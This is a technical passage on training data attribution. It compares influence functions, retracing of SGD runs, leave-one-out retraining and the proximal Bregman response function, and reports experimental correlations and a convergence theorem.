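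An example's influence can change during training, so its influence near the end can be a poor guide to its influence over the whole run. On MNIST, the network's influence rankings for the early and late windows had a Kendall's tau of only 0.18, and the late ranking had a tau of 0.20 with the ranking for the whole run. The rankings agreed more on the newsgroups data, where the corresponding values were 0.57 and 0.76.

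Retracing only the last epoch was enough for finding wrong labels. Xu and Wu flipped 12 training labels in a two-digit version of MNIST and checked the 12 examples that each method rated most harmful to a network. On average, influence functions found 2.9 of the flipped labels, retracing the whole run found 9.1, and retracing only the last epoch found 9.4. Retraining without each example in turn found 8.8.

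### Accurate answers to another question

Bae and colleagues offer a different defence of influence functions. They divide the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because retraining from the original starting parameters can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained model.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones.
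- The non-convergence gap arises because further training changes an unfinished model even if nothing is removed.
- Linearisation error comes from the first-order approximation.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product inexactly.

They measured each part by how much it changed the model's outputs on the training data, using 20 deleted examples per model. All five parts were small in logistic regression, but in neural networks the three gaps were much larger than the two errors. The non-convergence gap was the largest part for a small language model, which they trained for only 10 epochs because it soon began to overfit. On MNIST, this gap shrank as they trained a network for longer.

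Bae and colleagues regard the effect of further training as a nuisance. Suppose a parameter in the direction with curvature 0.001 has moved from 0 to 1 on its way to a minimum at 100. Another 100 updates would move it by about 1 more, with or without the example. Comparing the further-trained model with the original would mostly measure the effect of this extra training.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) removes the nuisance by changing the training objective. The new objective penalises departures from the trained model's predictions, which makes the current parameters optimal even if training stopped early. It also removes the example's contribution and includes a damping term. The PBRF is the resulting change in the model. The table gives the Spearman correlation on MNIST between influence function estimates and actual changes in test loss, for retraining that starts at the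 trained model and for the PBRF.

| Model | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

An influence function can give a good estimate of how an unconverged model would change if training removed one example's contribution and otherwise kept the predictions nearly the same. That may be enough to find mislabelled examples, but the estimate doesn't predict what the original run would have produced without the example.

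SGD-influence avoids this problem because both of its runs have the same number of updates. The non-convergence gap is therefore a good reason to reject comparisons with further-trained models, but not counterfactual runs of equal length.

### Influence functions as the limit of retracing

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that, under certain conditions, the derivative that retracing computes converges to the influence function, even if the loss is not convex. Its proof follows the parameters and their derivative together through SGD with randomly drawn batches. The main conditions are:

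- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The parameters and the derivative stay bounded, and the run approaches a set of local minima.
- Near those minima, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges quickly enough.
- At the minima, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the training loss has zero curvature, and the nonzero curvatures stay above some positive number.

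If the run approaches a minimum, the derivative approaches the influence function, computed by inverting only the nonzero curvatures, plus a possible component in the flat directions. This component depends on the history of the run and need not converge, but it is always zero for generalised linear models such as logistic regression. If the run approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some directions, the derivative should diverge, according to the paper.

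An experiment on the concrete data supports the theorem. The correlation between the predictions from retracing and from influence functions rose during training, eventually reaching about 0.9. The predictions agreed more closely at lower learning rates. The query's gradient had almost no component in the flat directions, so leaving those directions out made little difference. The experiment compares the two estimates only with each other, so it doesn't show how well either predicts retraining.

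The paper's other defence applies to the whole distribution of models that training might produce. It assumes that the probability of ending at given parameters falls exponentially as their loss rises. In the limit where nearly all the probability is at the lowest loss, adding the influence function's estimated parameter change to models from the original distribution approximates the distribution after a small reduction in the example's weight. If the reduction is small enough, no other smooth shift of the parameters gives a better approximation.

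Both results justify influence functions without requiring a single minimum, but neither applies to a run that stops early. The theorem about retracing requires the learning rates to sum to infinity so that total movement is unlimited, which corresponds to letting $\eta n$ go to infinity in the constant-curvature formula. Influence functions therefore become more attractive as training gets longer, especially since retracing then takes more computation and can accumulate more linearisation error.

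The theorem doesn't specify how much training is needed, and the amount can be far more than any real run provides. A learning rate of $0.1/t$ at update $t$ meets the theorem's conditions, but the rates sum to only 1.4 over a million updates. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the parameters would by then have completed about 1.4% of the response that the influence function predicts.
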